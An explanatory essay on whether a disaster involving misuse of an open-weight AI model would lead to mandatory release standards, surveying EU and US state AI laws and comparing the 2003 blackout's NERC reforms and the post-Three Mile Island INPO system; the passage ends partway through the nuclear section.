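# Whether an AI misuse disaster would lead to mandatory standards for releasing models

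## What is being asked, and what would count as a mandatory release standard?

An open-weight model is an AI model that its developer has published in working form, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Researchers and companies build on these models because they are cheap and can be used without anyone's permission. People can also use them to get help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Developers now mostly set their own safety standards for releasing models. If an open-weight model played a clear part in a disaster of this kind, would governments require developers to meet a safety standard before releasing a model?

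Three industrial disasters offer some evidence about whether a disaster leads to mandatory standards. In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. On 14 August 2003 a power failure spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. In April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed eleven people and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Companies in all three industries had previously decided much of their safety practice themselves, and some of that practice became binding afterwards. The comparison is weaker because these were accidents, whereas a misuse disaster would have a culprit outside the industry whom the developer could blame.

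### Why releasing weights is different

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Californian law defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs" (*California SB 53*, 2025, as reproduced by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). Someone who has the weights and the fairly short program that runs them has the model.

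A developer that keeps its model's weights private sells access over the internet. It can monitor users' requests, refuse some of them, close accounts, correct the model or switch it off. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls, because users can run the model on their own machines. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose, to remove refusals that the developer trained in.

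If a developer discovers a dangerous capability a month after release, it can withdraw a hosted model but not an open-weight one. It can delete the weights from its own site and cancel the licence, but copies will remain on other people's disks, and one copy is enough for someone to start distributing the model again. Any rule meant to prevent harm from open weights therefore has to apply mainly before publication.

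A release standard is a rule that sets out what a developer must test, show or prevent before making a model available. A weak standard requires the developer only to publish a description of whatever tests it chose to run. A strong one specifies the tests, sets the results that block release, and has someone other than the developer judge them. For example, it might require testing whether the model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen, even after an attacker has fine-tuned it. The difference between weak and strong standards matters more than whether the rule is mandatory, because a government can make disclosure compulsory and still leave every release decision to the company.

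Voluntary restraint faces a collective-action problem. A person planning an attack will use the most helpful model that is freely available. If one developer holds back a dangerous model and a rival publishes a comparable one, the attacker uses the rival's, and the first developer has lost users but barely reduced the risk. The cautious firm bears that loss alone, while the benefit of caution goes to everyone and appears only if all the firms near the frontier act alike. Restraint does help when the withheld model is well ahead of the alternatives, because it gives defenders time to prepare, but only until a competitor catches up. A common rule would solve the problem among the firms it covers. If it leaves out some firms because they are smaller or in another country, the same problem arises between the firms it covers and those it doesn't.

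### Two ways for a rule to bind

A rule is legally binding when a public authority can enforce it, or when the law makes a private body's rules compulsory. It is binding in practice when no law requires it but the consequences of ignoring it are too serious for firms to accept. An insurer may refuse to cover a firm that ignores the rule, customers may require compliance in their contracts, or other firms may be able to embarrass the firm. Rules that bind only in practice can be as effective as legal ones, but they depend on someone having both leverage and a reason to use it, and either can disappear.

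Self-regulation, in which an industry writes rules and applies them to itself, can bind in either way or not at all. An ordinary trade association usually binds its members weakly. Firms join voluntarily, fund its lobbying as well as its safety guidance, and can ignore rules they dislike or leave. A supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) also gets its money and much of its expertise from the industry, but membership is compulsory and a government agency oversees its rules and enforcement. The usual American example is FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers. Brokerages that deal with the public must join, FINRA can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA. Proposals for an SRO for AI developers are appealing partly because it could have staff and draft rules before any disaster gave it legal force.

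Two more terms recur in explanations of why disasters sometimes change rules. A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that pushes a problem up the political agenda, though it may not lead to a law. Firms have a shared fate when one firm's accident damages every firm in the industry, through public fear, lost customers or a government shutdown. This gives them a selfish reason to police one another, which can produce binding rules even where legislators do nothing.

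### What the law already requires

The effect of a future disaster has to be measured against the rules governments had adopted by December 2026, which are more numerous than the phrase "voluntary self-regulation" suggests.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The heavier duties apply to models "with systemic risk", for which the Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic used in training. The safety chapter of the EU's accompanying Code of Practice was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would come under these duties, according to its drafters' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site that tracks the Act. These providers must evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial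 testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists these duties in full, and none of them requires a model to reach a particular score.

The Code of Practice comes closer to a release test. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of its fourth commitment, signatories specify how much systemic risk they will accept and decide on that basis whether to go ahead with a model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a process that a provider must run before every major deployment decision, and judges it to go far beyond current industry practice. That may well be right, but the provider both writes the criteria and applies them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it is mildly binding in practice,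 because a provider that doesn't sign must demonstrate another adequate means of compliance to the Commission, which is probably more trouble than signing.

The Commission's strongest power operates after release. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, it may ask a provider to mitigate a risk where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, and may ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally requests, but the Act provides for fines on providers that do not comply. The powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. They suit hosted models much better than open ones, because taking down a provider's download page does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

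The Act gives open-weight developers limited relief. *Article 53* exempts free and open-source models from two documentation duties, but their providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, and *Recital 104* adds that an open-source licence alone is not enough to exempt a model from the obligations. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* notes that, under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it is limited to non-commercial use or demands a separate agreement above a certain number of users. A powerful open-weight model therefore has the same testing and mitigation duties as a closed one, and the Act sets no pass mark for either.

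In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie wrote in November 2026 that the administration had largely favoured voluntary safeguards and that the bills in Congress had not yet become law. Federal efforts include the June 2026 executive order and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model by emergency order.

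California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and New York and Illinois copied much of its wording. All three states define a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and reserve the heavier duties for "large" developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Before or at release, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and their results, but it need not show that the results were good. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 is a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047, the stronger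 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

The strongest clause in these laws requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and a breach can bring a civil penalty. If a company's framework promises that it will not publish the weights of a model above some danger threshold, publishing them anyway breaks the law. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, a step similar to the one in the historical cases. But the company still chooses the promise and can change it. The statutes give it 30 days to publish a material change and its justification, so on their wording a developer could apparently loosen its framework, release the model and publish the justification afterwards. The penalty is also small. California caps it at $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

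None of the three statutes exempts open weights. California defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which fairly describes publishing weights. The laws exclude from "catastrophic risk" any information that is publicly accessible in similar form elsewhere, unless it comes from a foundation model (a broad, general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore cannot use this exclusion to argue that its model adds no risk because a rival's already gives the same answers, which bears directly on the collective-action problem. The main gap for open models is in the thresholds. A developer whose model falls below 10²⁶ operations has no duties under these laws. A developer above that line with less than $500 million in revenue has to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, and is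 not subject to the main civil penalty. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation might then be necessary.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains a literal condition of release, because no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and payment of its share of the costs of administration. But the statement asks for the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, not for information about the model's safety.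 The new office within the Department of Financial Services that will run the scheme can write rules, and the Act expressly mentions further reporting and publication requirements but not tests.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a disclosure filing like New York's from 1 January 2027, and a framework and an annual audit from 1 January 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework and transparency section, describes material deviations and assesses internal controls. Because the audit is annual and looks at compliance, a company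 can release a model months before an auditor examines how it made that decision, which is too late to matter for open weights. The audits may have a slower benefit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay until 2028 gives people in AI safety about a year and a half to build the auditing expertise that the law needs, and a stricter standard would need the same expertise.

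As of December 2026, developers of the largest models must by law assess risks or publish their assessments, but none of these four laws makes release depend on passing a test set by someone else. A disaster could change this in quite different ways, as the three historical cases show. After the blackout, Congress made technical standards for the grid legally enforceable. After Three Mile Island, plant owners set up a private inspectorate whose judgements became very expensive to ignore, although no statute required them to join it. After Deepwater Horizon, the government tightened its own regulation, and the industry's new safety body gained no power over companies that didn't join. Whether an AI disaster would lead to mandatory release standards depends on which of these outcomes count as mandatory standards.

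## How did the 2003 blackout turn voluntary grid rules into law?

Since 18 June 2007, companies that own or operate the high-voltage electricity grid in the United States have had to follow technical reliability standards, and they can face fines of more than $1 million a day if they don't. Similar rules had existed for decades, but nobody could enforce them. The blackout of August 2003 pushed Congress to change that. By then the industry had been asking for enforceable rules for years and had already drafted most of the law.

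### Voluntary rules, 1965 to 2003

Supply and demand on a power grid must match from moment to moment. Neighbouring companies' networks are connected, so when one company's line fails, its power shifts to other lines, which may overload and fail in turn. Such a cascade can black out several states within minutes. Every company therefore has an interest in its neighbours trimming the trees near their lines and training their operators.

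On 9 November 1965 a cascading power failure cut off electricity to about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. A 1967 bill to create a council on power coordination did not pass, but it encouraged the utilities to set one up themselves. They founded the National Electric Reliability Council (NERC) on 1 June 1968, according to NERC's *Milestones*, a timeline of its standards. ("National" later became "North American", and in 2007 "Council" became "Corporation".) NERC published criteria for planning and operating the grid, but it could not punish a utility that ignored them. Compliance relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest, according to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025). First and Faugust are lawyers at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the agency that regulates interstate electricity,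 so their account is not disinterested, although they wrote it in a personal capacity.

After a blackout in New York City in July 1977, Congress allowed the federal government to propose voluntary reliability standards. The government never did.

Peer pressure was probably easier to sustain while each utility had a monopoly in its own territory, because it could recover maintenance costs from its customers and wasn't competing with its neighbours. From 1992 Congress encouraged competition in wholesale power. Abel, Parker and Stitt (2005) observed in *Electric Utility Restructuring*, a report by Congress's research service, that in many cases companies gained little economically by following NERC's standards. A company that spent less on reliability could sell power more cheaply, while its neighbours carried part of the risk. Developers of open-weight models face much the same collective-action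 problem.

In 1992 NERC's board declared for the first time that compliance should be mandatory, but it had no power to require it. After two large blackouts in the western states in 1996, some western utilities signed contracts agreeing to pay fines if they broke certain standards. These contracts bound only the companies that chose to sign.

In 1997 two panels, one set up by the Department of Energy and the other by NERC, concluded that the rules had to be mandatory and that this required a federal law. Both recommended an independent self-regulatory organization to write and enforce standards. NERC borrowed heavily from the way the securities industry regulates itself. According to First and Faugust, it had designed an independent board, a process for drafting standards and an enforcement programme within about a year.

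NERC also led the drafting of the legislation. The most contentious parts concerned the regional councils and the balance between state and federal power. NERC's board approved a consensus text on 1 February 1999. Its supporters included associations of private utilities, publicly owned utilities, rural cooperatives, independent generators and large industrial customers, as well as Enron, then a major energy trader. Members of Congress put the text into several bills to restructure the electricity industry, including the Clinton administration's, but none passed. In May 2001 the energy policy group led by Vice President Dick Cheney also recommended enforceable standards.

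Abel and colleagues recorded several objections. FERC had no experience of grid reliability and would have to depend on NERC's expertise. Companies might neglect a standard if the fine for breaking it was smaller than the profit. If the standards were too low, blackouts would still happen even when companies complied. Some people thought FERC should write the standards itself. Most of these objections are about how to design a mandatory system, and few people seem to have defended the voluntary one. The bills probably failed more because of their other provisions than because of these objections.

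### From the blackout to enforceable standards

The blackout of 14 August 2003 left about 50 million people without power in eight states and Ontario and cost the economy roughly $10 billion. A joint US–Canadian task force published its final report on 5 April 2004. It found that companies had violated NERC's standards and that this had contributed directly to the blackout. Trees had touched transmission lines. Operators lacked the alarms and monitoring tools to understand what was happening on their own systems, and their training had not prepared them to react in time or to warn neighbouring operators. Investigators had found the same weaknesses after earlier large blackouts.

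The task force's main recommendation was that the US government should make the standards mandatory and enforceable. This followed naturally from its finding that existing standards had been violated. If NERC had had no rule about trees, the obvious remedy would have been to write one, which NERC could have done without Congress. Ontario had made NERC's standards mandatory on 1 May 2002, fifteen months before the blackout, but it lost power anyway because the failure began in Ohio, where Ontario's rules did not apply.

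Congress still took two years to act. In November 2003 a large energy bill containing the reliability provisions stalled in the Senate, mainly over whether to protect the makers of MTBE, a petrol additive that had polluted groundwater, from lawsuits. Including the provisions in a larger bill gave them a route through Congress but also exposed them to disputes that had nothing to do with the grid.

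NERC rewrote its rules before the law made them mandatory. The existing rules were spread across operating policies, planning standards and compliance requirements, and the operating policies mixed what a utility "shall" do with what it "should" do. It would have been hard to fine a company for breaking rules in that form. By 12 November 2004 NERC had translated them all into 90 measurable standards, which it called Version 0. These largely restated what the industry already expected of itself rather than reconsidering what a safe grid would need. NERC's board adopted Version 0 on 8 February 2005 with overwhelming industry support. The standards took effect on 1 April but were still voluntary.

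The Energy Policy Act became law on 8 August 2005 and added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. According to First and Faugust, section 215 contained NERC's consensus language almost word for word. The table gives the main dates from NERC's timeline, with the time since the blackout rounded to the nearest month.

| Date | Event | Months since the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2004 | Task force recommends mandatory standards | 8 |
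| 12 November 2004 | NERC completes Version 0 | 15 |
| 8 February 2005 | NERC's board adopts Version 0 | 18 |
| 8 August 2005 | Energy Policy Act becomes law | 24 |
| 20 July 2006 | FERC certifies NERC as the standard-setting body | 35 |
| 15 March 2007 | FERC approves the first 83 standards | 43 |
| 18 June 2007 | Compliance becomes mandatory | 46 |

The law came six days before the second anniversary of the blackout. NERC's first enforceable standards followed 22 months later, 39 years after NERC was founded.

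NERC, its enforcement plans and most of its standards were ready before the law passed, which makes the second interval look long. But section 215 did not make any particular standard binding. FERC first had to write regulations, which it issued in February 2006, and then choose the body that would set standards. NERC applied in April 2006 and filed 102 standards, the 90 from Version 0 and 12 more. By the time FERC ruled on them there were 107. FERC approved 83 and held back the other 24 until NERC supplied more information. It also ordered NERC to improve 56 of the 83, about two-thirds, in more than 330 instructions. Version 0 probably still saved time, because NERC later took nearly two years on average to produce a standard, but it did not produce good rules quickly. The same could be true of a ready-made body for AI.

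First and Faugust credit the 2003 blackout with creating the political momentum to pass a text that was already several years old. Earlier blackouts offer a rough comparison. The one in 1965 led to a voluntary council, the one in 1977 to a legal power that nobody used, and those in 1996 to contracts between some western utilities. The 2003 blackout was the largest, but it was also the first after the industry had agreed on a draft law, and so few events can't show whether its size or the existing draft mattered more. Congress might also have eventually passed the reliability provisions without a blackout, since members had proposed such legislation in every Congress since 1997.

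### How section 215 works

Under Section 215, FERC certifies a single self-regulatory "electric reliability organization", which writes and enforces standards under FERC's supervision. NERC has held this role since 2006. Its rules must keep it independent of the companies it regulates while giving them fair representation. It must also spread its charges fairly among electricity users, and FERC approves its budget.

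Registration is compulsory. The law covers the users, owners and operators of the "bulk-power system", the interconnected transmission network and the generation needed to keep it reliable, but not the local lines that deliver power to homes. NERC registers companies by function, such as generator owner or transmission operator, and each standard applies to specified functions. A company that disputes its registration can appeal to NERC and then to FERC. For most of the period the register had between 1,200 and 1,400 entries. It recently grew to more than 1,800 because FERC pressed NERC to include more wind and solar operators.

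A new standard can begin with a request from any person or organization, including NERC's staff, or with an order from FERC. As FERC describes the process, a NERC committee decides whether the request has enough support and appoints technical experts to write a draft. The public can comment on the draft before ten groups of stakeholders vote on it. These groups include generators, transmission operators and large customers, but not householders. The draft normally needs a two-thirds majority. If it passes and NERC's board approves it, NERC files the standard with FERC.

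FERC may approve a standard if it is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but in FERC's interpretation, NERC still has to justify its proposal and FERC need not presume it is right. FERC cannot rewrite a standard it disapproves, so it must send it back to NERC. By 2025 it had sent back only three standards, three interpretations and one definition.

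FERC has relied much more on its power to order NERC to write or change a standard on a specific matter, and it can set a deadline. It often approves an imperfect standard so that the rules take effect, and orders improvements at the same time. NERC may meet the order in a way FERC didn't suggest, as long as its solution works equally well.

The weak point of this arrangement is that the companies bound by a standard vote on it. In 2010 FERC complained that voters had indefinitely delayed a change it had ordered, and told NERC to alter its rules. NERC and several trade associations objected that FERC was trying to dictate the content of standards. FERC replied that NERC could decide how to respond to an order but not whether to respond. Under the rule that followed, NERC's board can return a draft with instructions, hold a technical conference and then a second vote with a 60% threshold,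 or have a compliant draft written without the usual vote. The board did not invoke the rule until 2024, according to First and Faugust. Since 2023 the board has also been able to act without a FERC order in extraordinary circumstances.

NERC has delegated most of the policing to six regional bodies. They audit companies, carry out spot checks and receive companies' reports of their own violations. If a regional body or NERC imposes a penalty, NERC must file a notice with FERC. The penalty then takes effect unless the company asks FERC for a review within 30 days or FERC starts one itself. A company that loses at FERC can go to a federal appeals court. FERC can also investigate and punish violations directly.

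A penalty must bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation and take account of the company's efforts to fix it. The maximum was originally $1 million per violation per day. FERC raises its own limit with inflation, and by 2025 it had reached $1,584,648. NERC's guidelines set a lower figure, $1,291,894. Actual penalties vary widely. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million after a 2008 blackout, while the only penalty FERC has reviewed from scratch was $52,000. Companies settle nearly every case, including 981 of the 1,025 violations that NERC filed publicly in one format between 2011 and 2020.

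Section 215 is considerably stronger than the state AI laws, even though the industry writes the first draft in both cases. A power company cannot loosen a standard by itself, but a Californian AI developer can rewrite the safety framework that the law requires it to follow.

### Has the system worked?

The main evidence that the mandatory standards worked concerns trees. Transmission owners must now keep vegetation away from their lines, and no tree has set off a cascading blackout since the standards became mandatory. The worst vegetation outage since then, in 2007, affected about 40,000 customers and did not spread beyond one neighbouring system. First and Faugust are cautious about crediting the standards, and allow that the record may have been "sheer luck".

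Their caution seems right, because major blackouts are too rare for the record to show much. NERC's timeline lists five between 1965 and 2003, or about one every eight years. First and Faugust name two in the 18 years after the standards became mandatory, or about one every nine years. These hit Florida in February 2008 and Arizona and southern California in September 2011. The comparison is crude, since the blackouts differed greatly in size and the two lists weren't compiled on the same basis, but it gives no sign of a large improvement. Investigators of both later blackouts found that operators had not known enough about the state of the system, which was also one of the main problems in 2003.

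The clearest criticism is that the system is slow. In 2007 NERC expected to finish most standards within 12 months and complicated ones within 15. Three years later it put the average at 21.7 months, and it had responded to only about 15% of the instructions FERC gave with its first approvals. FERC kept adding more, issuing 819 instructions about standards between January 2007 and March 2016, of which NERC eventually dealt with 773. Companies complained that the work took their engineers away from running the grid. They also complained that FERC was too prescriptive, while FERC blamed NERC's procedures. Both complaints have some merit. NERC spent much of its first years as regulator repairing standards that were already in force.

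Enforcement also started badly. NERC and the regional bodies required the same full documentation for every violation, however trivial, and more than 1,200 violations were reported in 2008 alone. In October 2009 NERC tried to clear some of the backlog by filing 564 proposed penalties against 140 companies in one batch, most of them for older and relatively minor violations. It later based the amount of paperwork on the risk.

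NERC also found that it had made too many requirements mandatory. In 2013 FERC agreed to retire 34 that did little for reliability or duplicated others, and after a second review it approved the removal of 70 more. Until then, companies could be fined for breaking any of these 104 requirements. It is hard to say how much harm the requirements did, but checking them must have taken time that auditors could have spent on something else.

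### The test of cold weather

Extreme cold is a good test of the system because the danger was well known and NERC and FERC had legal powers to deal with it. Power stations fail in severe cold when water freezes in pipes and instruments, or when their fuel supply freezes. After a freeze in Texas in 1989, regulators recommended better protection, but the advice was not mandatory and companies gradually stopped following it. Many of the generators that failed in 1989 failed again in February 2011, according to FERC and NERC staff (quoted in BNN Bloomberg, 2021).

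The 2011 freeze interrupted power to 4.4 million customers in Texas and the Southwest over three days, according to NERC's *February 2011 Southwest Cold Weather Event*. On 16 August 2011, four years after reliability standards became mandatory, the staffs of FERC and NERC published a joint report. Among other things, it recommended that NERC write a standard on winter preparation. In June 2012, FERC's reliability office asked NERC by letter about its progress. In September, NERC opened the proposal for comment and invited engineers to join a drafting team, according to its *Project 2013-01 Cold Weather Preparedness* (2012).

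The team held a webinar for more than 200 participants in March 2013 and was about to publish a revised proposal. On 2 April NERC's staff told the team that the Operating Committee and the Reliability Issues Steering Committee, which advises on priorities, wanted the project to stop. According to the team's letter, published by NERC (2013), the committees believed that the root cause of the 2011 failures was that companies hadn't shared knowledge and business practices, and that a voluntary guideline should be the basis for addressing this. On 5 June NERC's Standards Committee rejected the proposal. In its July report, the steering committee ranked extreme weather as a "low priority". First and Faugust call this perhaps one of NERC's most regrettable missteps.

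FERC shares the blame with industry self-regulation, because it could have ordered a cold-weather standard at any time and did not. In 2013 it ordered a standard on solar storms, which can disturb power lines, and in 2014 it ordered one on physical attacks. The system could therefore produce rules without a new blackout when FERC insisted. On cold weather, FERC asked for a progress report and then dropped the matter.

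Severe cold caused further trouble in 2014 and 2018, and after the 2018 event NERC began work on mandatory standards. The standards were not ready when Winter Storm Uri struck in February 2021. The Texas grid operator had to order rolling blackouts totalling 20,000 megawatts, the largest deliberate cut in the United States up to then. Over 4.5 million Texans lost power, some for four days, according to FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* (2021). FERC later put the death toll at 210 or more.

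Freezing, a familiar problem, caused 44% of the unplanned failures at generating units, and four-fifths of those happened at temperatures the owners had said their units could withstand. Protecting just four types of component could have reduced outages in the Texas grid by 67%. Fuel problems caused another 31% of the failures, mostly because gas production and processing had broken down. Electricity standards do not bind gas producers, so NERC could have prevented only some of these failures.

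NERC filed its first cold-weather standards in June 2021, and FERC approved them on 24 August, just over ten years after the joint report on the 2011 freeze. NERC had written them in response to the report on the 2018 cold spell, though their timing makes them look like a response to Uri. The main standard, EOP-011-2, required generator owners to have a cold-weather plan, inspect their equipment every year and train their staff. Two others, IRO-010-4 and TOP-003-5, covered the information grid operators need, such as the temperatures at which a power station can run. All three took effect on 1 April 2023 (Jones Day, *FERC Approves New Cold Weather Reliability Standards*, 2021), more than twelve years after the 2011 freeze.

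The rules that did respond to Uri were stricter. NERC filed them on 28 October 2022, and FERC approved them on 16 February 2023 in its *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-3 and EOP-012-1* (2023). EOP-012-1 went beyond planning by requiring owners to protect their equipment against freezing and to draw up a corrective plan if the equipment could not cope with specified conditions. But owners could declare themselves exempt on technical, commercial or operational grounds. Existing power stations had 60 months to install the protection, and there was no deadline for completing the corrective plans. FERC ordered NERC to tighten all of these terms. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards* (2023) also lists ambiguity and a lack of objective measures among FERC's concerns. FERC pointed out that the industry had known about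 the problem since at least 2011, and that in a 2019 survey a third of generator owners and operators still had no provisions for winter.

These are the loopholes one would expect when the companies that must pay for a rule help to write it, and they remained even after a storm that killed at least 210 people. FERC could demand their removal because the law already gave it that power. NERC's revisions did not satisfy FERC at first, and FERC ordered more changes in June 2024. In January 2025 NERC's board used its emergency procedure to complete the next version. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025) approved that version on 18 September, and the standard took effect on 1 October 2025, more than four and a half years after Uri.

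## What did Three Mile Island change, and why did plant owners obey a private body?

The nuclear industry was already regulated when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted on 28 March 1979. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could refuse a plant a licence, inspect it, fine its owner and order a shutdown. No American agency had comparable powers over the reliability of the grid until 2005. After the accident, the NRC tightened its rules, and within a year the utilities set up a private inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). No statute required a utility to join INPO or take its advice, but every nuclear utility joined, and those that ignored it came to face serious consequences.

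### What the regulator changed

The accident did little physical harm outside the plant. Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer whom the NRC hired to investigate, concluded that any health effects on people nearby would be too small to measure. But Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004) describes how badly the accident frightened them. Officials gave conflicting information, the governor advised some residents to leave, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown, had opened twelve days earlier. Walker wrote as the NRC's historian, but he says the agency did not restrict him, and he reports its failings at length.

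Rogovin's team blamed management more than equipment. It found that the NRC had almost ignored operator training and the competence of the utilities' managers, and called the agency "not so much badly managed as it is not managed at all". A presidential commission under John Kemeny had already reached much the same view. Both inquiries recommended replacing the NRC's commissioners with a single administrator, but that did not happen.

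The NRC did make many other changes. It installed direct telephone lines to every operating plant, because communications had been very poor in the first days of the crisis. It expanded its programme of full-time inspectors at plants, set up an office to look for warning signs in operating records, and made it harder to qualify as a senior reactor operator. It also required owners to improve their instruments, radiation monitoring and supervision.

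Emergency planning caused the biggest argument. The industry and many members of Congress had warned that a hostile state or county could block a plant by refusing to plan, and the Senate had narrowly rejected proposals to let the NRC provide plans for states that refused. In August 1980, 17 months after the accident, the NRC still ruled that it would not license a new plant without a satisfactory emergency plan, which depended on the cooperation of state and local governments. The power grid's standards took 46 months to become enforceable after the 2003 blackout, partly because Congress had to act first. A government that already licenses an activity can respond faster than one that must first pass a law.

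Regulating management was harder. Any judgment of a plant's managers is bound to be subjective, and Walker records a lot of dispute over how the NRC should make one. INPO concentrated on management.

### Why the owners policed one another

The chief executives of the nuclear utilities set up a committee within two weeks of the accident. John Selby, chairman of a Michigan utility, described its work in *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events* that autumn, as Kemeny's commission was publishing its report. He said a steering committee under W. S. Lee of Duke Power and A. J. Pfister of Salt River Project was already designing INPO. The commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards, so it was apparently endorsing a plan the utilities already had. INPO began work in January 1980 with an annual budget of $11 million and plans to recruit 200 professionals.

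According to Walker, the executives had two motives. They realised that another serious accident at any plant could ruin the whole industry, including owners with good records. They also disliked the NRC's new interest in how they managed their companies, and hoped that better management would give the NRC less reason to intervene. The second motive probably helped to make INPO strict, because a lenient INPO would not have reassured the NRC.

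The best-known explanation of INPO, Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, centers on the first motive. Rees argues that the accident made communal self-regulation possible, with shared norms and peer pressure serving much of the purpose that fines serve elsewhere. Industry officials told him that before 1979 each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards the utilities united against what he calls "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". Both quotations come from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

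Federal law also tied the owners together financially, though fairly weakly at first. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what a plant's owner must pay the public after an accident. In 1975 Congress amended it so that if the damage exceeds the insurance on the plant that had the accident, every reactor owner in the country must pay a share afterward, called a retrospective premium. In 1979 this premium was at most $5 million per reactor, and nobody had to pay it for Three Mile Island because ordinary insurance covered the public's claims. Congress raised the maximum to $63 million in 1988.

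The Act's limit on liability also reduces the incentive to be careful. In the late 1980s, an expert panel pointed out in the National Academies' *The Regulatory Environment* that a catastrophe would cost more than a utility could be liable for, so utilities could not see the risk as the public did.

The owners probably had more to lose from the public's fear and the NRC's reaction to it. By early 1985 utilities had cancelled 28 plants, some nearly finished. Walker attributes the cancellations to falling demand for electricity, high interest rates and shoddy construction as well as protests and new regulation, so the accident was only part of the cause.

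### How a private grade came to bind

INPO inspects every nuclear site about once every two years. According to the oil spill commission's 2011 account, a team has about 20 people. A third are INPO's permanent inspectors, and another third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest join for a single inspection and cannot come from the company under review. The team studies the plant's data for two weeks, spends two weeks on site and takes another week or two to write up and discuss its findings. It watches crews handle simulated emergencies and looks at how managers find and correct mistakes. INPO matches industry salaries, which helps it recruit inspectors who know as much as the people they inspect.

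INPO discourages checklists. Unlike NERC, it doesn't fine anyone, so it can judge things that are hard to write into a measurable rule, such as whether supervisors put up with sloppy work.

INPO gives each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Around 2010, about 40% of sites had a 1, 40 to 50% had a 2, and most of the rest had a 3 or 4. Every year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them the grade of every site. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the conference dinner for all guests, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

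Claims Journal reported in 2010 that attendance at the meeting was mandatory. It quoted Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power: "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately." Morris added that he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but was less sure about two of its coal units.

Insurance gave utilities a financial reason to earn good grades from INPO. The utilities own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their own plants and charges lower premiums to sites with good grades. NEIL requires a policyholder to be an active member of INPO or to show how it will get equivalent oversight, and by 2011 no utility had tried the second option. The oil spill commission expected that if a utility left INPO, NEIL's board would soon discuss cancelling its cover. The industry had intended from the start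 to tie insurance to membership. Selby said in 1979 that joining INPO would be voluntary, but that he expected membership to be a condition of the new insurance. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), by a former head of INPO, lists an ultimatum of mandatory membership among the reasons why INPO worked.

If a company doesn't respond, INPO can take its complaints to the company's board of directors. INPO also meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. After Congress passed a law in 1982 calling for better training, the NRC let INPO set the criteria and accredit each utility's training programme, and only reviewed how INPO did this.

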